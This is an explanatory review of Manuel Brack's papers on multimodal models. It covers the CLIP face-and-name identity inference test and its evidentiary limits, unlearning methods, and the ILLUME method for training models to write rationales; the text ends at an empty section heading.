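# Manuel Brack's work on privacy and interpretability in multimodal models

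## Brack's papers and the ideas they rely on

Manuel Brack is a machine-learning researcher who works on large generative models, mostly ones that handle both images and text. Between 2022 and 2024, he and colleagues in Germany published three papers on what such models retain about people and how to explain their outputs. In one, they tested whether CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text matches an image, has learned to connect a person's face with that person's name. In another, they trained a model to give written reasons that people accept. In the third, they built a method for finding which parts of an input drove an output.

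Brack studied computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, began a doctorate there in 2022, and from 2023 also worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Two internships at Adobe led to a permanent move in 2025. According to Brack's personal page, Brack is now an Applied Research Scientist in San Jose at Adobe Firefly, the company's generative image tools. Brack also holds an adjunct position at hessian.AI, an AI research centre in the German state of Hesse, and leads its research on large generative models. An earlier version of the page says Brack aims to investigate what these models can do, where they fail and how they affect society, and to give users more control over the meaning of what the models generate.

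That last aim dominates Brack's doctoral thesis, *Instructing Generative Image Models* (Brack, 2025), which presents methods for steering image generators, including ways to suppress unsafe or biased pictures. This is the better-known part of Brack's research. The thesis abstract lists five methods, but not the two explanation methods, ILLUME and AtMan.

Brack's later work is broad. The CSAuthors entry *Manuel Brack* lists at least 37 papers from 2022 to 2025. Two from 2025, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* and *ActivationReasoning*, continue his work on what happens inside a model. No paper listed for that year follows up his work on faces and names. *UniFusion* (Li, Brack and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to encode the instructions for an image generator. Its project page credits Brack with leading the evaluation and the writing.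 For 2026, the ACL Anthology author page *Manuel Brack* lists a paper on Chronoberg, a collection of English books spanning 250 years that lets researchers study how word meanings shift.

Brack's role in the three earlier papers varies. *ILLUME* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) lists Brack and Patrick Schramowski first, as equal contributors. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists Brack fourth of six authors, after three joint first authors from the German AI company Aleph Alpha. *ILLUME* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and *ATMAN* at NeurIPS, both main conferences in the field.

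The CLIP study first appeared as *CLIPping Privacy* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2022), which Brack did not co-author. Its abstract already described the test and its main finding. Brack was third of six authors on the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024). The core idea therefore predates Brack's authorship, and ILLUME is the paper Brack most clearly led. Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, who also reviewed the thesis, are co-authors on all three papers.

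### How CLIP matches images and text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many heavily searched articles are about people, so the dataset very probably includes photos of public figures paired with their names.

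CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. At each training step, Radford and colleagues took a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and compared every image with every caption, giving about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 were real pairs. They then adjusted both networks to move the embeddings of real pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Training minimised the average of two errors, one for picking the right caption for each image and one for picking the right image for each caption.

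They first trained the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write such varied things next to pictures. Only matching captions to images was a much easier task. It was four times as efficient as a simplified version of word prediction, as measured by later performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification.

This objective applies to faces and names in the same way as to any other images and words. If captions containing a person's name repeatedly appear beside photos of that person's face, linking the two reduces the training error, just as linking the word "dog" to pictures of dogs does.

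To use the trained model, someone supplies an image and a list of candidate texts. The first step is the cosine similarity between the image embedding $u$ and each text embedding $v_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{u \cdot v_k}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The second step multiplies each similarity by a scale $s$, and the third, the softmax function, converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

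$$p_k = \frac{e^{s c_k}}{\sum_j e^{s c_j}}$$

The scale is learned during training. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Suppose the photo shows a woman named Anna Weber, the scale is 100, and the three captions have the invented similarities below.

| Caption | Cosine similarity | After scaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of Anna Weber | 0.28 | 28 | 95.2% |
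| A photo of Maria Rossi | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a bicycle | 0.20 | 20 | 0.03% |

The probabilities differ much more than the similarities because the scale multiplies the small differences in similarity before the exponential magnifies them. At the starting scale of about 14, the same three captions would get roughly 51%, 33% and 16%.

The probabilities also depend on which captions are in the list. Removing Anna Weber's name while keeping the scale at 100 raises "A photo of Maria Rossi" to 99.3%, although the photo matches that caption no better than before. A high probability therefore means only that a caption fits better than the others in the list, not that it is true. Anyone using CLIP to test for a particular name has to account for this, since some name will always rank first.

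Web captions are rarely a single word, so Radford and colleagues put class names into the sentence "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. A fuller phrase can also resolve ambiguity, because "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete.

### How a model like MAGMA writes text

ILLUME and AtMan both need a model that can write text, which CLIP can't do, so they use MAGMA. Eichenberg, Black and colleagues built it at Aleph Alpha with partners at Heidelberg University and described it in *MAGMA* (2021). They started from GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave it a way to take in pictures.

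A language model of this kind first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. It then processes the sequence of vectors and predicts the next token. The network doesn't require that the vectors come from words. Any vectors of the right length will do, and MAGMA exploits this in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder processes the picture. Eichenberg and colleagues take its output before the encoder condenses everything into one embedding, so they get a grid of vectors, each tied to a region of the image. With one version of CLIP the grid is 12 by 12, which makes 144 vectors.
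2. A small component called the image prefix converts each of these to the length that GPT-J expects.
3. The converted vectors go in front of the vectors for the text, and GPT-J continues the sequence one token at a time.

The language model has never seen image vectors, so it needs some adjustment. Eichenberg and colleagues left all of GPT-J's own parameters fixed and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, between its parts. An adapter takes the vector $h$ passing through the network and adds a correction to it:

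$$A(h) = h + \lambda \, W^{up} \varphi(W^{down} h)$$

Here $W^{down}$ compresses the vector to a shorter one, $\varphi$ sets negative entries to zero, $W^{up}$ expands the result to its original length, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Because the compressed vector is short, the adapter has few parameters to train.

The model was trained on captioning, learning to predict the next token of a caption from the image and the preceding text. The final dataset had about 25 million image-text pairs. Training changed only the image encoder, the image prefix and the adapters. GPT-J's weights were left unchanged to preserve what it had learned from text, and removing the adapters restores the original language model exactly.

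The resulting model answers questions about pictures in free text. When asked what had caused the mess on a carpet, it answered "The dog." Its performance also depends on how the prompt begins. Starting with "A picture of" raised its score on one captioning benchmark from 7.5 to 57.1, so a low score can result from either a badly chosen prompt or a missing ability.

Both of the later methods depend on this design. Brack and colleagues wanted to carry a language model's ability to give reasons over to questions about images. They compared MAGMA with two other vision-language models, found it the most suitable, and retrained only its adapters. Deiseroth and colleagues needed a model that puts pieces of images and text in one sequence, so that the same procedure could reduce the influence of either.

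For their early experiments with MAGMA, Eichenberg and colleagues used a public dataset whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic placeholder. Models trained on it constantly produced the placeholder, even for images with no people in them, which was one reason they assembled a different dataset. Removing names from captions can protect privacy by taking away the most direct way for a model to link names to faces, but this crude method also damaged the model's ordinary captions.

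### Membership inference, identity inference and face recognition

The CLIP study is easily mistaken for a study of face recognition. Suppose a newspaper published a photo of Anna Weber at a conference in 2019, with her name in the caption, and someone later trained a model on images from the web.

Membership inference tests whether that particular conference photo was in the training data. The tester needs the photo itself, and a positive result applies only to that photo.

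Identity inference tests whether the training data contained anything about Anna Weber. The tester can use holiday snapshots that were never online. If the model consistently matches these pictures to her name, it most likely learned the link between face and name from its training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues call their version the Identity Inference Attack (IDIA). This test is more practical for someone who suspects that a company has used their pictures, because people seldom know which of their photos a web crawler collected.

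Face recognition identifies the person in a picture or decides whether two pictures show the same person. It need not reveal anything about the system's training data. A conventional system can recognise someone because its operator added their passport photo to a reference list after training ended.

Identity inference uses a model's recognition of a person as evidence that the person's data was in its training set. The tester already knows who is in the pictures and includes the correct name among the candidates. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster (2025) therefore treats the IDIA as a form of membership inference and distinguishes it from identity extraction, where an attacker starts with photos of a stranger and tries to get the model to name them. Extraction is more alarming for the person in the photo, but successful identity inference doesn't by itself show that extraction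 is possible, because choosing the right name from a list is easier than producing it without one.

### Written rationales and relevance maps

"Explanation" also has two meanings in these papers. Deiseroth and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Ben likes to eat burgers and", which a language model completes with "fries".

A rationale is a reason in words. For this sentence it might be "because people often order fries with a burger". The model writes it the way it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. A person can read it and judge whether it makes sense.

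A relevance map scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. Deiseroth and colleagues compute these scores by weakening the model's use of one word at a time and measuring how much harder it becomes to predict "fries". Weakening "burgers" has by far the largest effect, so "burgers" gets the highest score. For a picture, each small patch gets a score, and the map looks like a heat map laid over the image.

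A written rationale and a relevance map can disagree. A model could write the sensible sentence about burgers and fries even if the word that most influenced its prediction was "eat". The rationale would then be convincing but lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. A relevance map at least comes from an intervention on the model, but it only highlights "burgers" without explaining why burgers should lead to fries.

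Brack and colleagues define the task as a function $f(i, q, a) = e$, where the model receives an image, a question and an answer and produces an explanation $e$. Because the answer is part of the input, the model is justifying an answer it was given. They add that an explanation in this sense "does not target the interpretability of the model's output". High ratings for ILLUME's rationales are therefore evidence that the model has learned what sort of reason people find fitting, but they don't show how it arrives at its answers.

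## Testing whether CLIP has learned a person's face and name

Some name always ranks first, so the IDIA uses many photos and captions instead of relying on a single match. Hintersdorf and colleagues assume the tester can send queries to the model but can't see its training data or internal workings.

### How the test works

Suppose Anna Weber wants to test a model on herself:

1. She collects up to 30 photos of her face.
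2. She draws up a list of 1,000 possible names that includes her own. In the experiments, the other names were random combinations of common American first names and surnames, half of them male and half female.
3. She puts every name into 21 templates, such as "a photo of X", "a person named X" and "X at a gala".
4. For each template, CLIP picks the best-matching name for each photo. The name it picks most often is that template's answer.
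5. She counts the templates whose answer is her own name. One is enough for a positive verdict.

If $z_i^*$ is the answer for template $i$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{21} \mathbb{1}[z_i^* = \text{Anna Weber}]$$

and the verdict is positive when $S \geq \tau$, with the threshold $\tau$ set to 1.

This rule is lenient in two ways. The true name has to be the most frequent answer for only one of the 21 templates, and it can be the most frequent even without a majority. If CLIP matched six photos to Anna Weber and the other 24 to 24 different names, that template would count for her. A stricter tester could raise the threshold but would then miss more people who are in the data.

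### What the experiments found

To measure error rates, the researchers needed to know who was in the training data. OpenAI never released the data it used for CLIP, so they used models that others had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, and searched all the captions for names. They began with 507 actors for whom they had at least 30 photos each, and all of them appeared in the captions. They then added 18 European actors who seemed less likely to appear on English-language websites, eight of whom were absent. Finally, they dropped everyone with 300 or more appearances, which left 144 people who were present and eight who were absent.

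Because absent celebrities were so scarce, the second experiment deliberately added people to its training data. It used CC3M, a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced names with general words such as "actor". Hintersdorf and colleagues used a face recogniser to find 200 actors who rarely or never appeared in CC3M, then added captioned photos of 100 of them and left the other 100 out. They trained 18 models on the resulting data, one for each combination of three architectures and six image counts per added person (75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1).

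The main results, with 30 test photos per person, were:

| Training data | People present / absent | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, under 300 images per person | 144 / 8 | above 69% | 0% |
| CC3M, 75 images per person | 100 / 100 | above 95% | below 1.8% |

The test also worked on people who appeared far less often. With 10 images per person in CC3M, it found about two in three people. With 25 to 50 images per person among LAION's 400 million, it found about three in five on the largest model. With a single image per person in CC3M, it found 24.9% on ViT-B/32, one of the three architectures, though the model had processed each image 50 times during training.

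The choice of photos made little difference. Over 20 repetitions with different random selections, the true-positive rate had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points. Using more than about 20 photos helped little.

A person can be in the training data even if the test result is negative. The test missed up to three in ten of the people in LAION, and three in four when CC3M contained only one image of the person.

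It's also unclear how well these results carry over to private individuals. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only public figures, partly because they needed many photos of each person and partly to avoid exposing anyone else. Captions for photos of actors usually give a full name, and the researchers checked that the planted captions did. A model has much less to learn from a family photo captioned "Mum at the beach". Several of the templates also suit celebrities, such as "actor X" and "a photo of the celebrity X".

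### How often would the test be wrong about someone who is absent?

The perfect score on LAION is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only eight people could have produced a false positive. If the false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none among eight people is $(1-p)^8$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 31%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about that level (a one-sided 95% bound). The 20 repetitions don't narrow this range, because they used other photos of the same eight people.

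The CC3M results are better evidence because they cover 100 people absent from the data. Two errors in 100 would put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at about 6%. With a true-positive rate of 69% and a false-positive rate of 31%, a positive result is only about twice as likely for someone in the data as for someone outside it, whereas with rates of 95% and 1.8% it is over 50 times as likely. But the CC3M models were small-scale and classified only 14% to 21% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 63% to 73% for the LAION models, so their error rate may not hold for a stronger model.

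Hintersdorf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few false positives. A model guessing at random picks the right name for one photo with probability 1/1000, so they put the chance of picking it for all $k$ photos at $(1/1000)^k$, which would be $10^{-30}$ for ten photos.

This calculation treats photos of one face as independent, which they aren't. If Anna Weber's appearance leads a model to match one photo with her name by accident, it will probably do the same with the next. The starting figure of 1/1000 is also too low, because half the names on the list belong to the other sex, and a model that can tell men from women is choosing among only about 500. Names also suggest age and origin, so a model might pick out a German name among American ones for a face it associates with Germany. None of the eight absent Europeans produced such an error, which is mildly reassuring,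 but the few false positives on CC3M would almost never have occurred if the formula were right.

### Whether a positive result could serve as evidence in court

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the test's low error rates make it "especially interesting to use as evidence in court cases". Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no test of this general kind can provide such evidence for a commercial model.

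Their argument starts from the premise that a judge would need to know how likely a positive test result would be if the company had not used the data. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without the data and counting how often the test comes out positive. An outsider can't do this, because the training set is secret and the retraining would be enormously expensive.

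The test can instead be run on other people who are known to be absent, as in the CC3M experiment, but this gives an average over people that may be wrong for the person in court. Suppose another Anna Weber is a politician of about the same age and appearance, with many captioned photos on the web. The test could be right about 99 absent people in 100 and still be nearly certain to be wrong about the Anna Weber in court. Hintersdorf and colleagues assumed that their actors' names were distinctive, which is reasonable for actors but not for most people.

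Zhang and colleagues do accept one kind of ranking test, and at first sight the IDIA resembles it. Let someone draw an item $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ before the company collects its data, and later check whether the model ranks $x$ among the top $k$ items in the set. If the model never trained on $x$, and the draw had no influence on its other training data, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \leq \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

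No retraining is necessary because the randomness comes from drawing the name. If Anna Weber's name were drawn at random from the list of 1,000, each template would have a 1/1000 chance of picking it by accident, however similar her photos were. Over 21 templates, the total risk would be at most 2.1%. This bound is much weaker than $10^{-30}$, but it would be guaranteed to hold.

But parents don't choose names at random. Their choices correlate with sex, generation, language and family origin, all of which also show in a face. A model can learn those associations from other people's names and faces, so the bound doesn't apply, and the objection still holds for the IDIA.

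A person could make the test sound by planting random "canaries", as Zhang and colleagues recommend. These are meaningless strings that a data owner hides in published material. For faces, this would mean posting photos under an invented surname drawn from a list of 1,000, then checking years later which surname the model matches most strongly to the photos. This would not work for pictures that a crawler has already collected. Their two other sound options are watermarking data before publication and getting the model to reproduce long passages of it, but neither suits a model that only scores how well images and text match.

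Zhang and colleagues' second objection is that publishing something changes what other people publish. A model trained without the Harry Potter books would still rank "Harry Potter" above an equally plausible invented name, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. This defeats a claim that the company used the books, but not a claim that it used data about a person, so the IDIA withstands this objection better than the first. If the model learned Anna Weber's face from someone else's repost of her photo, it still learned it from data about her.

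Work on other models supports this distinction. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on news articles that were absent from the training data, although near-copies of them were present. A standard test, calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly reported 99.7% of these articles as present. But the same kind of score indicated very well whether the model had seen *some* version of the article. The experiments used language models and small image classifiers, not CLIP, but the same logic applies to a person's photos.

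Evidence also accumulates over many items. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of a language model's training, randomly including one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Even with a near-identical comparison model, they could identify only 3.8% of documents seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. When they combined 13 matched pairs, they could detect training on the collection about four times in five. An IDIA tester similarly combines evidence from many pictures, but lacks the matched partners and comparison model that made those error rates measurable.

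A learned link between a face and a distinctive name is therefore good reason to suspect that a person's data was in the training set. It gives little evidence about any particular photo, and no one can reliably estimate the test's error rate for a commercial model. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of such tests for text, calling them insufficient on their own. They point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on training with copyrighted books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical test of the model. A positive IDIA result may be most useful as grounds for demanding a company's records.

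### Whether more capable models leak more

Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that more capable models reveal more about their training data. They offer little support for this trade-off and call their experiments "not conclusive".

On LAION, the largest of three models had a true-positive rate 11.75% above the smallest and 3.6% above the middle one. "Does CLIP Know My Face?" attributes the increase to model size. However, most of the improvement came between the two weaker models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have almost the same number of parameters. They differ mainly in whether they divide the picture into patches of 32 or 16 pixels a side, so processing faces in more detail may matter more than model size.

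Model size made no noticeable difference on CC3M, although the largest image encoder had more than twice as many parameters as the smallest. With 75 images per person, all the models scored above 95%, which left little room for differences, but results were also similar across architectures with fewer images.

A comparison between the two datasets fits the proposed trade-off better. The LAION model identified about three in five people who each appeared in roughly one in 10 million training pairs, while the CC3M models did about as well only when each person's share of the training pairs was some 30 times larger. But the datasets, architectures and training runs all differed, so the comparison can't show that capability caused the difference. It does show that a dataset's huge size doesn't protect someone who appears in it a few dozen times.

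### Later tests

Later researchers have tried to remove the need for photos or to extend the idea to image generators. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) hid parts of a face and measured how consistently a generator reconstructed the hidden parts. They reported success rates of up to 92%, but on small face datasets and with full access to the model.

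In the IDIA, the tester must submit photos of the person whose privacy is at stake. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, avoid this with a method called UMID. They start from random noise and adjust it step by step to make the model's image embedding match the embedding of a name. They repeat this many times and measure how close the matches are and how much the results vary. A name that the model has linked to a face should give close and consistent matches. For comparison, they run the same procedure on 100 gibberish strings and flag names whose results differ.

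On one CC3M-based model with a single training image per person, UMID flagged 98% of the people in the training data, and 86% of the people it flagged were in the data. Half the people tested were absent from the data, so UMID wrongly flagged about 16% of those absent. One likely reason is that an unfamiliar real name still differs from gibberish. On ViT-B/32, UMID's accuracy was 68.4%, hardly better than the 67.7% that Cheng and colleagues report for the IDIA with only three photos. Their IDIA figures need some caution, because the reported precision and recall imply a lower accuracy than the one listed.

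UMID also needs access to the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. It therefore suits a regulator who has the model's files more than a person who can only query the model through a web form. Cheng and colleagues trained their own models because they consider public LAION-trained models unreliable for such tests. LAION has so much unindexed data that nobody can be sure a given person is absent from it. This is a further reason to rely on the CC3M results over the LAION ones.

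The test in *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) requires neither photos nor access to the model's internals. The researchers collected the names of 1,269 public figures, from the very famous to the obscure, and paired each with a similar invented name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They had each of four image generators draw four pictures for every name. If a generator has learned a face, its four pictures should show the same person, and that person should differ from the faces it draws for other names.

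The method worked best on the generator SDXL-Base, where a real name scored higher than an invented one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other three generators reached 77% to 79%. For the least famous tenth of names, the result was close to guessing. Alper and colleagues take this as a sign that the generators hadn't learned those faces, and they advise against relying on the method alone for any single name. The method also tests for something narrower than the IDIA does, because someone's photos may be in the training data even if the generator can't draw that person.

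### Removing a person from a trained model

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and, under the "right to be forgotten", ask it to delete that data. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that companies would comply with such requests for web-scale datasets, since someone would have to check the matches by hand. They also cite a US case in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without their specific consent.

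Retraining a large model for each such request would be very expensive, so researchers work on unlearning. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) proposes one method, which three of the CLIP study's researchers developed with Daniel Neider and without Brack. The method retrains the text encoder for a few minutes so that a person's name gets the same embedding as a neutral term such as "a person". A second part of the training objective keeps the embeddings of all other text the same. The researchers tested it on people whom the IDIA had detected, so the attack's true-positive rate started at 100%. The rate fell to zero when they removed up to 64 names at once, with almost no loss in general accuracy.

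Faces were harder to remove than names, because a face changes with angle, light and age while a name is always spelled the same way. When the researchers redirected faces to an average face in the image encoder, the IDIA failed completely for one or two people but began to succeed again as the number grew. Removing 64 faces also lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly five percentage points. They suspect that removing only a name leaves other associations in place, so the model might still link "Terminator" to Arnold Schwarzenegger. Because the IDIA misses many people who are in the training data, a negative result after unlearning can't prove that the information is gone.

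*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025) changes only one layer of the network. Its method, SLUG, looks for a layer that matters a lot for the chosen person and little for everything else, then moves that layer's parameters in a direction that pushes the person's name and pictures apart. Accuracy in naming the removed person fell from 73% to zero, while accuracy on other celebrities fell from 61.4% to 58.3% and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Cai, Tan and Asif used between 1,000 and 6,000 image-text pairs of each person, far more than exist for most people.

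In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested current unlearning methods, including SLUG, and found that many of them often hide what a model has learned about a person instead of deleting it.

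## Training a model to give reasons that people accept

When someone asks MAGMA to justify an answer about a picture, it often repeats the answer or writes something like a caption. Over many attempts, it occasionally gives a good reason. Brack and colleagues designed ILLUME to select these good reasons and train the model on them. People only have to recognise a good reason, which is easier than writing one.

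### How the loop works

Take a photo of a kitchen, the question "What room is this?" and the answer "Kitchen". Each round has three steps:

1. The model receives the image, the question, the answer and a phrase that invites a reason, such as "seeing that". It writes up to 25 rationales, five at each of five temperatures.
2. A critic marks each rationale as fitting or not fitting.
3. The researchers train MAGMA's adapters, the small layers added to its language model, on the fitting rationales.

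The updated model then writes new rationales for the training questions, and the rounds continue until they bring no further progress.

Temperature controls how much the samples vary. As with CLIP's captions, softmax turns scaled scores into probabilities. Here the scores are for the possible next tokens, and the scale is $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. If "refrigerator" scores one point higher than "sink", the model picks it about three times as often at a temperature of 0.9, but about 22,000 times as often at 0.1. Text sampled at low temperatures is safe and repetitive, and raising the temperature adds both variety and nonsense. The researchers used temperatures from 0.01 to 0.9 and limited each choice to the most probable tenth of the vocabulary.

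The training step minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{vqa}(X^A, X^E) + b \cdot \mathcal{L}_{exp}(X^E), \qquad b = \frac{n(X^A)}{n(X^E)}$$

Here $X^E$ is the set of questions with a selected rationale, $X^A$ is a set of plain question-answering examples without one, and $n$ is the number of examples in a set. The first part penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low probability, and the second does the same for the selected rationale. There were about ten times as many plain examples as rationales, so a $b$ of about ten kept the plain examples from outweighing the rationales.

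The plain examples are there to prevent forgetting. A network trained repeatedly on a small, narrow set tends to lose earlier skills. In this loop the damage would also accumulate, because the weakened model writes the next round's rationales.

For the kitchen photo, the model's best rationale before any training was "it is kitchen". After one round it was "there is a refrigerator", and after three it was "there is an oven and refrigerator", which exactly matches the human explanation in the dataset. The model never trained on that explanation, so it must have generalised from rationales it had written itself. But each of these rationales was chosen from many samples for its similarity to the human explanation, so they don't show what the model would usually write.

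### Benchmark results

Brack and colleagues tested the method on two collections of human-written explanations. VQA-X covers questions about everyday photos, and ACT-X covers pictures of people doing things such as sports or housework.

In these runs, a formula called ROUGE-L replaced the human critic. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in two texts, then combines the fractions of each text that those words make up into a score. Suppose the human reason for "giraffe" is "they are tall and have spots" and the model writes "they are standing and eating". They share "they are … and", which is three of the model's five words and three of the person's six, for a score of about 0.5. Rationales scoring at least 0.7 counted as fitting.

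The main measure of success was CIDEr, which compares phrases of up to four words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so "refrigerator" counts for more than "there is". Scores can exceed 100 and aren't comparable between datasets.

| Dataset | CIDEr before training (validation set) | CIDEr after ILLUME (test set) | CIDEr after training on all human explanations (test set) | Rationales selected by ILLUME | Human explanations |
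|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 31.1 | 60.2 | 73.8 | 3,541 | 29,459 |
| ACT-X | 17.1 | 64.7 | 93.0 | 2,387 | 12,607 |

On both datasets, ILLUME closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on every human explanation. It scored 2.7 points higher on VQA-X and 13.2 points lower on ACT-X than a model trained on an equal number of human explanations.

The VQA-X comparison is less impressive than it sounds. In a separate one-round experiment, the researchers trained on 1,207 of the model's own rationales and reached a validation score of 48.9. Human explanations for the same questions gave 50.7, but 1,207 human explanations for randomly drawn questions gave 64.5, close to the 65.2 that ILLUME reached on the same validation set after eight rounds. The model probably writes acceptable reasons mostly for questions it already handles well, and so has less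 to learn from those reasons.

This weakens the claim that ILLUME needs only minimal feedback. With 25 rationales for each of VQA-X's training examples, a human critic could have to make more than 700,000 judgements per round. A sensible critic would take shortcuts, such as stopping at the first good rationale, but writing 1,200 short reasons might still be less work than judging the rationales.

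When the researchers raised the ROUGE-L threshold to 0.9, only 80 rationales remained, but one round of training on them still increased CIDEr from 31.1 to 42.2. A model can't learn much about the world from 80 rationales, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning what a reason should look like.

The plain question-answering examples were essential on ACT-X. After two rounds of training on explanations alone, the CIDEr score was 14.8, lower than before any training. Adding the answering task for the same questions raised it to 25.4, and adding many further questions raised it to 43.7. On VQA-X, however, the score after one round was higher without the further questions (48.9) than with them (44.6). The further questions may matter mainly when the training set is very small or when training runs for several rounds.

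ILLUME failed on CLEVR-X, whose questions require logical reasoning about scenes of simple geometric objects. CIDEr rose from 15.2 to 20.6 in the first round, then fell to 14.9, while ROUGE-L fell throughout. The number of fitting rationales dropped from 3,342 to 1,642, leaving less to train on. Brack and colleagues attribute the failure to language models being unable to learn logical rules from a few examples. But MAGMA could learn to write such explanations when it trained on the full set, reaching a CIDEr of 273.

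The method also needs a model that gives a decent reason at least sometimes. Two other vision-language models, OFA and BLIP, only repeated the answer for 63% and 89% of the VQA-X validation questions, so a critic had little to select from.

### A trial on photos rated immoral

One task had no existing explanations, so the researchers judged the model's rationales themselves. They used photos from the Socio-Moral Image Database that people had given an average moral score below 2 out of 5, with 208 for training and 66 for testing. The model completed variants of the prompt "Is the image content immoral? Yes, because". The researchers rated each rationale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (unusable) and trained the model on those rated 1 or 2.

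| Model | Excellent | Excellent or satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 of 66 | 9 of 66 |
| After one round | 8 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| After two rounds | 26 of 66 | 44 of 66 |
| Retrained from the start on all selected rationales | 28 of 66 | 51 of 66 |

For one training photo, the untrained model gave the rationales "It hurts" and "The girl is lying on the grass". None of its rationales for that photo were good enough to train on, but after one round of training it wrote "It is displaying the act of bullying".

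The jump from 9 to 42 is too large to be an accident, but the difference between 44 and 51 is small for a test of this size. A chart of the test results classifies each photo by its best-rated rationale, so 51 of 66 probably means that the model produced at least one good reason for 51 photos. Someone who reads only its first attempt might see a lower rate. The method's developers also rated the rationales themselves, and they report no measure of agreement between raters.

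### Whether this aligns the model with people

Brack and colleagues describe the trained model as "aligned to the human preferences", but no person expressed a preference in the benchmark runs. ROUGE-L compares each rationale with a human explanation, so the human explanations determined which of its own rationales the model trained on, even though it never trained on the explanations directly. The researchers then measured success by overlap with other explanations from the same dataset. The scores therefore show that the model learned to write explanations more like the human ones in VQA-X, which is related to giving reasons people accept but not the same.

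The paper's examples show the difference. "He is smiling" scored only 0.2 against "he has a smile on his face". For the giraffe, "it has long legs and neck" scored zero, while the useless "they are standing and eating" scored 0.5.

In reply, the researchers accept that overlap scores correlate poorly with human ratings, especially when distinguishing mediocre from good text, but argue that the scores can still identify bad text and so test whether a method works at all. They say they simulated the critic only to compare ILLUME with other approaches on standard benchmarks. They intend ILLUME for tasks where no human explanations exist and a person gives the feedback.

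The first reply works for the large early gains, when the model went from repeating answers to giving reasons, but not for small differences such as the 2.7-point advantage on VQA-X. People could have rated a sample of the VQA-X rationales too. The dataset's creators included human evaluation in their own tests because automatic scores don't always match human preference, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025). The second reply is fair, but it means the claim of alignment depends on the trial with 66 photos.

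Another weakness of that trial is that its prompt already gave the verdict. ILLUME trains a model to justify an answer it is given. The benchmark prompts also contained the correct answer, which kept the comparison between models fair.

The trial did not test whether the trained model would invent an offence if given a photo of a family picnic and the prompt "Yes, because". Every photo had a low moral score, so the trial never prompted the model to justify a false accusation or tested whether the critic would reject one. If the model would fluently defend any verdict, its rationales could make a moderator more confident in a wrong decision. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), with Brack as a joint first author, likewise trained a later set of image-safety models on machine-written rationales generated from prompts that included the safety rating to be explained.

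### How ILLUME compares with other feedback training

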